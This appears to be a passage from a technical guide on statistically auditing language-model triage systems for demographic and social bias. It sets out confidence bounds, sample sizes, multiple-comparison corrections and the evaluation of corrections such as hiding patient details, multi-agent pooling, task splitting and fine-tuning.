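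### Calculating the bound and the number of pairs

For a simple rate, such as the share of pairs with a downward jump of two levels, the auditor fixes the limit, counts the shifts and calculates an upper 95% confidence bound. The model passes only if the bound is below the limit. If x of n independent pairs shift, the bound U is the true rate at which x or fewer shifts would occur only 5% of the time:

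Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. When nothing shifts, this reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the resulting formula, U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. For 300 pairs without a flip, U is 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true flip rate is below about 1%. If four of the 300 pairs flip, the observed rate is only 1.3%, but the bound is 3.0% and the model does not pass a 2.5% limit.

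A test that allows no shifts often fails models that are within the limit. If the limit is 1% and a model's true rate is 0.5%, the model has only a 22% chance of showing no shifts in 299 pairs. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed for such a model to have a 90% chance of passing. Axelsson describes 90% as a common target for equivalence and non-inferiority trials. With that many pairs, the model can have up to 17 shifts and still pass.

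| Limit | Fewest pairs, if none shift | Pairs needed if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 510 |
| 2.5% | 119 | About 1,020 |
| 1% | 299 | About 2,550 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 25,500 |

The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more pairs the auditor needs. If the true rate were three-quarters of the limit, the numbers in the last column would be nearly five times as large. Small audits therefore can't show that a model meets a strict limit. With 352 cases, the pediatric audit could support a 1% limit for one phrase only if that phrase changed no answers. Most audits are too small to verify a limit of one two-level jump in 1,000 pairs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) found the same problem for rare harms in general. In such cases the auditor should publish the upper bound on the true rate. Finding no jumps in 500 pairs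 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%, and reporting only the count would sound more reassuring.

For a net shift, the whole interval must lie between the two limits. If d pairs cross downward and u cross upward, the net shift is (d − u)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(d + u − (d − u)²/n) / n.

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, which gives each of the two one-sided tests a 5% error rate. Axelsson notes that the European Medicines Agency requires a 95% interval, which is stricter. Suppose the shelter phrase moves 40 of 1,000 borderline patients from level 2 to level 3 and 15 from level 3 to level 2. The net downward shift is 2.5%, with a 90% interval from 1.3% to 3.7%. If the limits are 2.5% downward and 5% upward, the model does not pass, because the interval extends beyond the downward limit.

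The noisier the model, the more pairs this test needs. If 5.5% of pairs cross the border in either direction and the true net downward shift is 1.25%, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 90% chance of a pass. If 20% cross, the number rises to about 11,000. Testing a limit of 1% in either direction, as in the sample limits for race, takes about 6,000 pairs even if the true net shift is zero and only 5.5% of pairs cross.

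Positive controls need a lower bound instead. If at least 90% of patients must move to level 2 when the note mentions last year's heart attack, 96 correct responses out of 100 are enough, because the lower bound is 91.1%, but 95 are not. *RubricWorld* (2026) accepts a revision to an automatic grader's instructions only if the lower bound on repaired errors is high enough and every upper bound on new errors is low enough.

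### Using the same case more than once

The 300 pairs must come from 300 different cases. If an auditor adds ten phrases about housing to each of 30 cases, the ten answers for one patient tend to shift together, so they provide less information than answers for ten different patients would. A standard correction is to divide the number of pairs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per case and ρ measures how similar the results within a case are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

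*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, 20 to each prompt. With ρ at 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the responses were equivalent to only about 407 independent ones. At the same ρ, the auditor's 300 housing pairs would be equivalent to about 90, and if no answers flipped, the upper bound on the flip rate would be roughly 3.3% instead of 1%. Kaur cautions that this shortcut is approximate and recommends modeling the dependence directly. When no answer has flipped, however, the data contain no information about ρ, so it is safest to count cases rather than pairs. If none of 30 cases flips, up to 9.5% of similar cases could still flip in response to at least one of the phrases.

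Repeated runs can add even less information. When Aljohani and colleagues ran their 352 plain cases five times, seven of the ten models gave exactly the same answers each time.

When some answers do shift, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random whole cases from the sample and recalculating the result, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates this. But *GYROval* (2026) warns that common methods for grouped data understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. The ChatGPT Health test had only 14 cases, so even its wide interval for race may be too narrow.

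The auditor should also report shifts and totals in the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses was harmful.

### Many contexts and subgroups

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 20 contextual phrases and approves it only if it passes every test. The auditor does not need to correct for the number of tests to prevent a wrongful approval, because a model that breaks any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But a model that stays within every limit may well fail at least one test. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing all 20. The auditor needs larger samples to give such a model a fair chance of approval.

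Concluding that a model exceeds the limit requires a correction for multiple comparisons. If the model's true rate were exactly at the limit for all 20 phrases, the chance of wrongly finding at least one violation would be 64%. Holm's method reduces this to 5%. It compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction must cover every comparison the auditor made, including those missing from the final report.

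If a developer submits 20 versions of a model and keeps whichever passes, that version may have passed by chance. Even if all 20 break the limit, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. The auditor should therefore record every attempt and test the chosen version again on new cases.

Passing overall also doesn't show that a model stays within the limit for every subgroup. If 50 of 1,000 pairs involve patients over 80 and the model's output shifts in none of the 1,000, the upper bound on the shift rate is 0.3% overall but 5.8% for the older patients. The auditor should name the important subgroups in advance and recruit enough cases for each.

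### Rare level 1 cases and the mix of patients

A downward shift endangers level 1 patients most, and they are among the hardest to test in large numbers. They made up 5.9% of the Boston visits from which *EQUITRIAGE* drew its cases. A random sample of 300 such visits would include about 18 level 1 patients, and if none of the 18 shifted, the true rate could still be 15%. A random sample would need about 5,100 visits to include 300 level 1 patients, so it is better to select extra level 1 cases deliberately. Level 1 cases made up 16.8% of the *EQUITRIAGE* sample.

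Extra cases help only if the model assigns the level being tested. Gemini-3-Flash assigned level 1 in 1.6% of its answers and put 78% of the true level 1 patients in level 2. A model that rarely assigns level 1 has few patients to shift out of it, so a low rate of such shifts would not be reassuring.

Selecting cases deliberately also changes the average. Suppose a model shifts 10% of level 1 cases and 2% of all others. Its overall rate would be 3.3% in a sample with the *EQUITRIAGE* mix but just under 2.5% among the Boston patients. The auditor can correct for this by calculating a rate for each type of case and weighting it by that type's share of real patients. The interval must use the same weights.

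Weighting can't make up for patients who are missing from the test. Kaur points out that finding no failures in one mix of cases puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another unless some assumption links the two, because all the failures could be among the missing cases. For example, the pediatric audit left out children with no medical history, so its results can't show how often those children's levels would shift.

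### Limits chosen after the results

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs shift, giving an upper bound of 2.9%, and the hospital then raises its limit from 2.5% to 3%. The model now passes, but the test's 5% error rate no longer holds, because a hospital that can move the limit after seeing the results could pass any model. Changing the main measure or dropping awkward cases at that stage has a similar effect.

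Stopping early is a less obvious version of the same mistake. An auditor who recalculates the bound after every 100 pairs and stops as soon as it falls below the limit will pass too many bad models. If the auditor wants two chances to pass the model, using a 97.5% bound each time keeps the total error rate at or below 5%.

Axelsson recommends publicly registering the limit, the type of interval, the main analysis and the sample size before the test. If the hospital later finds a good reason to change the limit, such as better evidence about the harm of delay, it should publish the reason and test the model again on new cases.

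### Pass, fail or undecided

Huang and Hooker propose three verdicts. A model passes if the whole interval is within the limits and fails if all of it is outside them. Otherwise the auditor has too little information to decide. The table applies this rule to invented results for borderline patients, with limits of 2.5% for a net downward shift and 5% for a net upward shift, which is shown as a negative number.

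| Pairs | Down | Up | Net shift | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 10 | 0.2% | −0.6% to 1.0% | Pass |
| 10,000 | 250 | 100 | 1.5% | 1.2% to 1.8% | Pass |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 1.0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 40 | 15 | 2.5% | 1.3% to 3.7% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 70 | 20 | 5.0% | 3.5% to 6.5% | Fail |

The model in the second row has a real but small shift. A shift of this size is acceptable for insurance or housing under the sample limits, but the developer would still have to investigate any consistent shift for race.

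If the pattern in the 200 pairs continued, about 360 pairs would be enough for one of the two undecided models to pass, so more testing is worthwhile. The other model's estimate is exactly at the limit, and even thousands more pairs might not show whether it is within the limit. Its developer would do better to reduce the shift.

The auditor should set a maximum number of cases in advance. If the result is still undecided after that many cases, the hospital should withhold approval. A model that fails any limit fails the whole audit, and approval requires a pass on every limit.

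### When to repeat the test

A pass applies to the model, prompt and settings that the auditor tested. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) notes that a company can change its model after an audit, even in ways that don't change its answers to the audited cases. Huang and Hooker recommend collecting all the answers within a short period and recording the model version with each one.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking GPT-4.1-Nano to reason step by step raised its flip rate from 9.9% to 46.9%. A hospital should therefore repeat the full test after any change to the model, prompt, temperature or triage note format. It should use new cases, since the developer may have adjusted the model to the old ones.

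Companies can also update a commercial model without telling the hospital. A monthly check on a fixed set of 300 cases, with and without added context, would detect large changes with little effort. If a normally stable model gives the same answers as before on all 300 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar cases have changed. If the model is noisier, the auditor has to compare the number of changed answers with the noise floor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model.

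Each new version must meet the original limit, because comparing it only with the previous version allows a gradual decline. If every update may be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could make the model five points worse without failing any comparison. Axelsson describes the same danger in medicine, where researchers compare each new treatment with one that was already slightly weaker than its predecessor.

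If a hospital starts seeing more older patients and the audit already included enough of them, the auditor can reweight the existing results without collecting new answers from the model. If the hospital opens a children's department or begins receiving patients by helicopter, the audit probably included few similar cases, so the auditor has to test the model on those patients before staff rely on it for them.

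## Correcting a model that responds to the wrong information

A developer whose model fails the audit can change the text it reads, combine several answers, divide the work between steps, or retrain the model. Each option takes more effort than the one before, and each can remove information that should affect urgency. A lower flip rate therefore isn't enough to show that a correction has worked.

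### Four prompts compared

The simplest corrections change only the text sent to the model. *EQUITRIAGE* compared three of them with its standard prompt, using the same five models and the same pairs of cases. One deleted the patient's name, age and gender and replaced "he" or "she" with "they". Another added an instruction to judge only clinical severity and treat identical cases identically. The third told the model to work through the complaint, vital signs and expected resources before choosing a triage level.

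Each cell of the table gives the flip rate when the patient's gender and name changed, followed by the weighted kappa for agreement with nurses' levels.

| Model | Standard prompt | Details hidden | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% / 0.60 | 0.5% / 0.58 | 11.7% / 0.60 | 11.6% / 0.01 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% / 0.44 | 63.5% / 0.21 | 48.9% / 0.37 | 63.9% / −0.02 |
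| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% / 0.54 | 11.9% / 0.45 | 11.3% / 0.51 | 57.5% / 0.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% / 0.50 | 13.5% / 0.46 | 34.3% / 0.43 | 46.9% / 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% / 0.46 | 4.8% / 0.42 | 38.1% / 0.42 | 46.9% / 0.27 |

Hiding the details nearly eliminated Gemini's flips but left DeepSeek's flip rate near 12%. With the details hidden, the two versions of a pair are identical, so DeepSeek's remaining flips are noise rather than a response to the details, and they no longer go mostly against women. This unreliability needs a different remedy, such as taking the majority answer from several runs.

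These pairs can't show whether a model still picks up indirect clues, because both versions contain the same ones. For example, a contraceptive pill in the list of medicines reveals the patient's sex in both. Deleting a field from a form is also much easier than finding every clue in a written note, where a phrase like "her husband" also reveals the patient's sex.

### Hiding age

In all five models, agreement with nurses fell when the researchers hid the patient's details. The most likely reason is that the models no longer had the patient's age, which affects the risk of many dangerous illnesses. For example, three women with the same ache under the breastbone might have a 0.5% risk of a time-critical illness at age 25, 3% at 58 and 7% at 80. If level 2 is for patients whose risk is above 4.8%, only the oldest woman belongs there. A model that isn't given age might assign all three the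 average risk of 3.5% and put them all in level 3.

Hiding a patient's sex from the model can also be dangerous, for example when a woman with abdominal pain could be pregnant. *EQUITRIAGE* left out obstetric cases, so its results probably understate this danger.

The researchers also tested Gemini and DeepSeek on a version of the cases that hid the name and gender but kept the age. Gemini's answer differed from its answer to the original case 18.0% of the time and DeepSeek's 12.9%, with female-to-male ratios of 0.95 and 1.25, respectively. The researchers conclude that age carries part of DeepSeek's bias against women.

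That conclusion doesn't follow, because the original cases still stated the gender. The 1.25 therefore comes from comparing corrected answers with uncorrected ones, not women with men under the corrected prompt. If both versions of a pair show only the age, they are identical, so the model can't favor either sex. The switch between online services also makes Gemini's 18.0% hard to interpret.

For most complaints, it is therefore better to keep age and hide name and gender, restoring sex when it affects how dangerous the complaint could be. The published results don't include agreement with nurses for the version that kept age, so it is unclear how much accuracy this would recover.

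### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The fairness instruction helped only Gemini, and only partly. Gemini's flip rate stayed the same, but its female-to-male ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, which is compatible with no difference between the sexes. DeepSeek's ratio hardly changed, at 2.12.

In Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, flips became about three to four times as common. Some of the extra flips may be noise, since the researchers did not submit identical text twice with this prompt. But noise can't easily explain the change of direction in GPT-4.1-Nano, whose ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.80. Under the standard prompt, women received the less urgent level in about 0.5 more pairs per 100 than men did, a negligible difference. With the instruction, men received it in about four more pairs per 100 than women did, so the instruction apparently introduced a larger shift against men.

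Even a model that follows such an instruction perfectly can lose useful information, such as the patient's age, which this one listed with gender, race and name as details that must not influence the answer. A better instruction would list only facts that have no bearing on urgency and state that their medical consequences still count. For example, the model should ignore "lives in a homeless shelter" but not "has missed her heart medicines for a month".

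More precise wording doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. In the pediatric audit, GPT-OSS-120B changed about 41% of its answers despite an instruction to ignore the added facts. Aljohani and colleagues didn't test a prompt without that instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the number of changes.

Step-by-step reasoning did the most harm. It lowered agreement with nurses in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. In DeepSeek, it roughly doubled the disadvantage to women, who received the less urgent level in about 8.6 more pairs per 100 than men did, up from 4.4. This gap grew even though the female-to-male ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, because flips became much more common.

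Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because it assigned level 1 to 93% of patients. The researchers suggest that the models treated each risk factor they listed as another reason for urgency. Part of the collapse could instead come from how the researchers extracted the levels. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so if the cap cut off an answer before its last line, their program might have read a number from one of the steps as the level.

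None of the five models reasons at length unless prompted to, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason before answering. A developer should test reasoning on the model in question and read some complete answers.

### Corrections at the end of a team's discussion

Some clinical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that discussion removes individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes racial differences. They wrote five versions of each of 120 real emergency cases, describing the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or not mentioning race.

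The researchers built teams from five open models: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama. Each team had five copies of one model, all reading the same version of the case. The copies first answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading some of the others' answers. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. The teams had four structures:

- **Shared pool:** every copy read all the others.
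- **Ring:** each copy read its two neighbors.
- **Chain:** each copy read only the one before it.
- **Hub:** one copy read the other four, which read only the hub.

In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the team's decision was more urgent on average for the Black version of a patient than for the White version. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels, or a net difference of one level in about 2 to 7 of every 100 patients. It was already present in the individual answers, and no structure reliably reduced it. The chain produced the largest gap for Qwen3 and Llama, the shared pool for Mistral, the ring for MedGemma and the hub for Phi-4. A mixed team, with one copy of each model, had a gap of 0.017 in the same direction.

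The 20 results are not independent, because they share the same cases and models, and Wang and colleagues report the gaps without significance tests. But they ran each combination three times, and the gap did not favor the White version in any of the 60 runs, though three runs had no gap.

One case shows how discussion can hide the difference. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. When he was described as White, all five copies of the model chose level 3. When he was described as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two changed to level 2 after reading the others' answers. Both teams ended in unanimous agreement, though one level apart, so a nurse who saw only one version would have no reason to suspect a problem.

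The models' explanations didn't help either. In another test with two of the models, the team's level differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the final step by either adding an instruction that race must not influence the decision or removing race from the case description used in that step. Each change moved the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, with no consistent improvement. The corrections came too late because the five answers that the final step combined already reflected the patient's race.

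Giving a warning about stereotypes to every copy and to the final step widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The warning may have drawn attention to race and led the models to overcompensate, but the experiment can't show this.

Developers have to test the whole deployed system. The auditor should run each version of a patient's case through every step, including any that summarizes the record, and compare the final decisions. Testing each model separately could miss a difference that arises when the models interact, and testing only the final step could miss one that an earlier step has already turned into an ordinary-looking triage level.

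### Pooling answers across versions

Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each copy of the model in a team a different version of the same patient and gave the final step a version without race. In one case, the five copies first gave levels 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4, then all gave level 3 after two rounds of discussion.

After discussion in the shared pool, the gap between the copies that read the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. In the ring, it was 33% to 100% smaller. In the chain, which never brought all five views together, the gap widened in three of the five models.

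Those percentages measure how closely the copies came to agree, not how much fairer the final decision became. The system reads the same five versions whatever the patient's race, so its decision can't depend on the stated race even if the copies still disagree.

Removing race from the text that every copy reads is a simpler way to get the same guarantee. Wang and colleagues also tried this in the shared pool, and on 60 cases with a recorded level, the average error stayed within about 0.02 levels of the ordinary team's. They argue that pooling could still help when a note reveals race indirectly. However, they did not test this, and adding five different labels would leave the indirect clues in place.

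Neither method makes the answer shared by all groups correct. With race removed, the teams still rated 37% to 53% of the 60 cases as less urgent than the recorded level, so some of the higher urgency ratings for Black patients may have been right. Lowering those ratings to match everyone else's would pass a test of equal treatment but leave more patients undertriaged.

Pooling also works with a single model if it judges several versions of the same patient separately. *EQUITRIAGE* proposes using the most common answer to the male and female versions, but with only two answers, any disagreement is a tie. Always choosing the more urgent answer would break the tie but disadvantage other patients. If the two answers differ for 12% of patients, about 6% of all patients would move to a more urgent level.

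A developer who pools a model's answers across several versions of a case should vary only the facts that have no bearing on urgency. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with an ache had a heart attack last year. If four of five versions of her case left out the heart attack, the combined answer would mostly reflect a patient who never had one.

### Keeping social facts for the care plan

A more thorough redesign divides the task into two steps. The first step receives the symptoms, vital signs, age and relevant medical history, and assigns the level. The second step also receives information about housing, insurance, language and support at home, and plans for an interpreter, a social worker or a safe discharge, but it can't change the level.

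Living in a shelter would then affect where the woman goes after treatment but not how soon a doctor sees her. This avoids deleting information that staff need later. The evidence for this approach is indirect. The teams in *Disparity Laundering* lost little accuracy when they couldn't see race, but none of them tried withholding information about housing or insurance.

Withholding those facts could do more harm, because they are sometimes clinically relevant. For example, a drowsy patient who slept outside in January may have hypothermia. The second step therefore needs a way to send clinical findings back to the first. For this patient, it can prompt staff to measure body temperature and then send the result to the first step, which can revise the level.

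The same care applies to any model that prepares the text for the first step. If that model describes the same pain as "severe" for a housed patient and "reported" for a homeless one, the first step will receive biased information even if the text doesn't contain the word "shelter". An auditor would find this only by testing both steps together.

The separation can't be complete for advice to people at home, because circumstances such as living alone without a phone affect how soon someone should seek care.

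### Asking for missing clinical facts

A model often relies on context because the clinical description is incomplete. The cases in *EQUITRIAGE* lacked much of what a triage nurse would notice, including the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing, ability to walk and mental state. They also lacked the time course of the symptoms and any report from an ambulance crew. A model that can request these facts has less need to rely on the patient's sex or housing.

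In an invented example, 100 women in shelters have the same ache. Twenty-five have missed their heart medicines and have a 9% risk of a time-critical illness, while the other 75 have a 1% risk. The average risk is 3%, so a model given only their shelter status assigns them all to level 3. If overtriaging a woman does 1 unit of harm and undertriaging her does 20, undertriaging the three women expected to have such an illness does 3 × 20 = 60 units of harm.

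If triage includes a question about medicines, the model can put the 25 women in level 2 and the other 75 in level 3. On average it overtriages 22.75 women and undertriages 0.75, so the harm is 22.75 + 0.75 × 20, or about 38 units. The model also doesn't need to treat living in a shelter as a reason for urgency.

Asking helps only if the model uses the answers. Srirag and colleagues found that models could identify warning signs late in a conversation but often didn't change the level in response. Questions also take time, and some patients can't answer. A model should never delay the response to a seizure or severe breathlessness to complete a list of questions. If nobody can supply a missing fact, the model should ask staff to examine the patient.

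A model's choice of questions can also be biased. It might ask a housed woman whether the pain spreads to her arm, but ask a woman in a shelter whether she uses drugs. An auditor can prepare a fixed set of answers for each case, let the model question both versions of the patient, and compare the questions as well as the final levels. Requiring a short set of questions for each complaint would reduce the difference, and the model could still ask others.

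### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning takes the most effort because it needs training cases, reliable levels and a new round of testing. The most encouraging example is the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from the pediatric audit, which had about a third as many shifts as its base model and responded more strongly to dramatic clinical findings. But it also responded less to some facts that can matter.

When Aljohani and colleagues added that an ambulance crew had called ahead, the base model raised the urgency in 27.6% of cases. The fine-tuned model raised it in 4.3% and lowered it in 6.3%. Crews often call ahead because they are worried about a patient, so the fine-tuned model may be missing a useful warning.

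One possible reason is that the training data excluded patients whose arrival the hospital had prepared for, along with most level 1 patients, and so contained few serious emergencies accompanied by a call from the crew.

A phrase about safety concerns at home raised the urgency in 33.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 3.7% afterward. This drop may be less of a loss, because the prompt included an instruction to ignore such concerns and the phrase described no injury or distress. Clinicians would need to judge the individual cases to establish whether either change is good or bad.

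EquityGuard is a training method designed specifically to reduce the influence of social facts. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, used it on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral v0.3. They trained each model on sets of three texts. One had no social facts, one added a single fact such as race, and one added another, such as low income. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, each set carried the penalty

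max(0, m + d(no facts, one fact) − d(no facts, two facts)),

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts and m is a margin, set at 1. The penalty reaches zero only when the text with two facts is farther from the plain text than the text with one fact is, by at least m. This is an odd way to make a model ignore social facts, because it rewards the model for treating the second fact as a meaningful difference.

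EquityGuard had mixed results in a test of matching patients to clinical trials. It narrowed the range of Llama's ranking scores across racial groups from 67.7–72.6% to 69.9–70.6%. But Llama's score for patients described as disabled fell from 79.1% to 59.9%, and Mistral's score for low-income patients fell from 73.4% to 56.7%.

With EquityGuard, Llama's average error rate on medical exam questions fell from 21.2% to 19.8%. The researchers had removed questions specifically about sex or race, so they couldn't tell whether the models still used those facts when relevant. They also didn't test triage, so EquityGuard is not yet a sound basis for correcting a triage model.

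The evidence that it helps to have a model look up similar cases is weaker still. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) tested this on only ten cases and judged success partly by higher p-values, which alone do not show that bias has fallen.

### Checking that the model still responds to illness

A correction can produce excellent fairness figures by making a model useless. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini put nearly everyone in level 1. As a result, its female-to-male ratio was 1.00, and the shares of women and men it put in level 1 or 2 differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

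The developer should therefore run the same positive controls before and after the correction. Dramatic findings such as a seizure are not enough, since the fine-tuned model passed those tests while its response to ambulance crews' warnings nearly disappeared. Each correction needs controls for the information it is most likely to remove:

| Correction | Information at risk | Control to add |
|---|---|---|
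| Hiding age or sex | Higher risk in older patients, possible pregnancy | The same borderline findings at ages 25, 58 and 80; abdominal pain in a woman who may be pregnant |
| Instruction to ignore social facts | Medical facts mentioned alongside them | "Lives in a shelter and has missed her heart medicines for a month" |
| Pooling versions | Relevant facts missing from some versions | Last year's heart attack, stated in the original record |
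| Social facts only in the care plan | Exposure to cold, missed treatment | A drowsy patient who slept outside in January |
| Asking questions | Facts that emerge late | A heart attack mentioned only in the last answer |
| Fine-tuning | Facts rare in the training cases | A crew's warning together with the findings that caused it |

Clinicians first decide which level each control case needs. The developer then counts the cases where the model's answer went from right to wrong after the correction, and those where it went from wrong to right.

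Suppose that after a correction, a model loses the right response in 12 of 300 cases and gains it in 3. The net loss is 9 cases, or 3%, with a standard error of √(15 − 9²/300) / 300, or about 1.3%. The upper 95% bound on the loss is therefore 3% + 1.645 × 1.3%, or about 5.1%. A hospital that had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 5% could not yet approve the correction.

The corrected model must also meet the original minimum for each control. A model that responded to only 60% of heart attacks before correction is still unacceptable if it responds to 60% afterward. The developer should also compare undertriage rates before and after correction, because agreement scores such as kappa count errors in both directions and can hide an increase in undertriage, the more dangerous error.

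If the correction passes, the developer still has to repeat the shift tests on the whole system with new cases. If it fails on one kind of information, the developer can often narrow the correction instead of abandoning it, for example by restoring the patient's age while still hiding the name.
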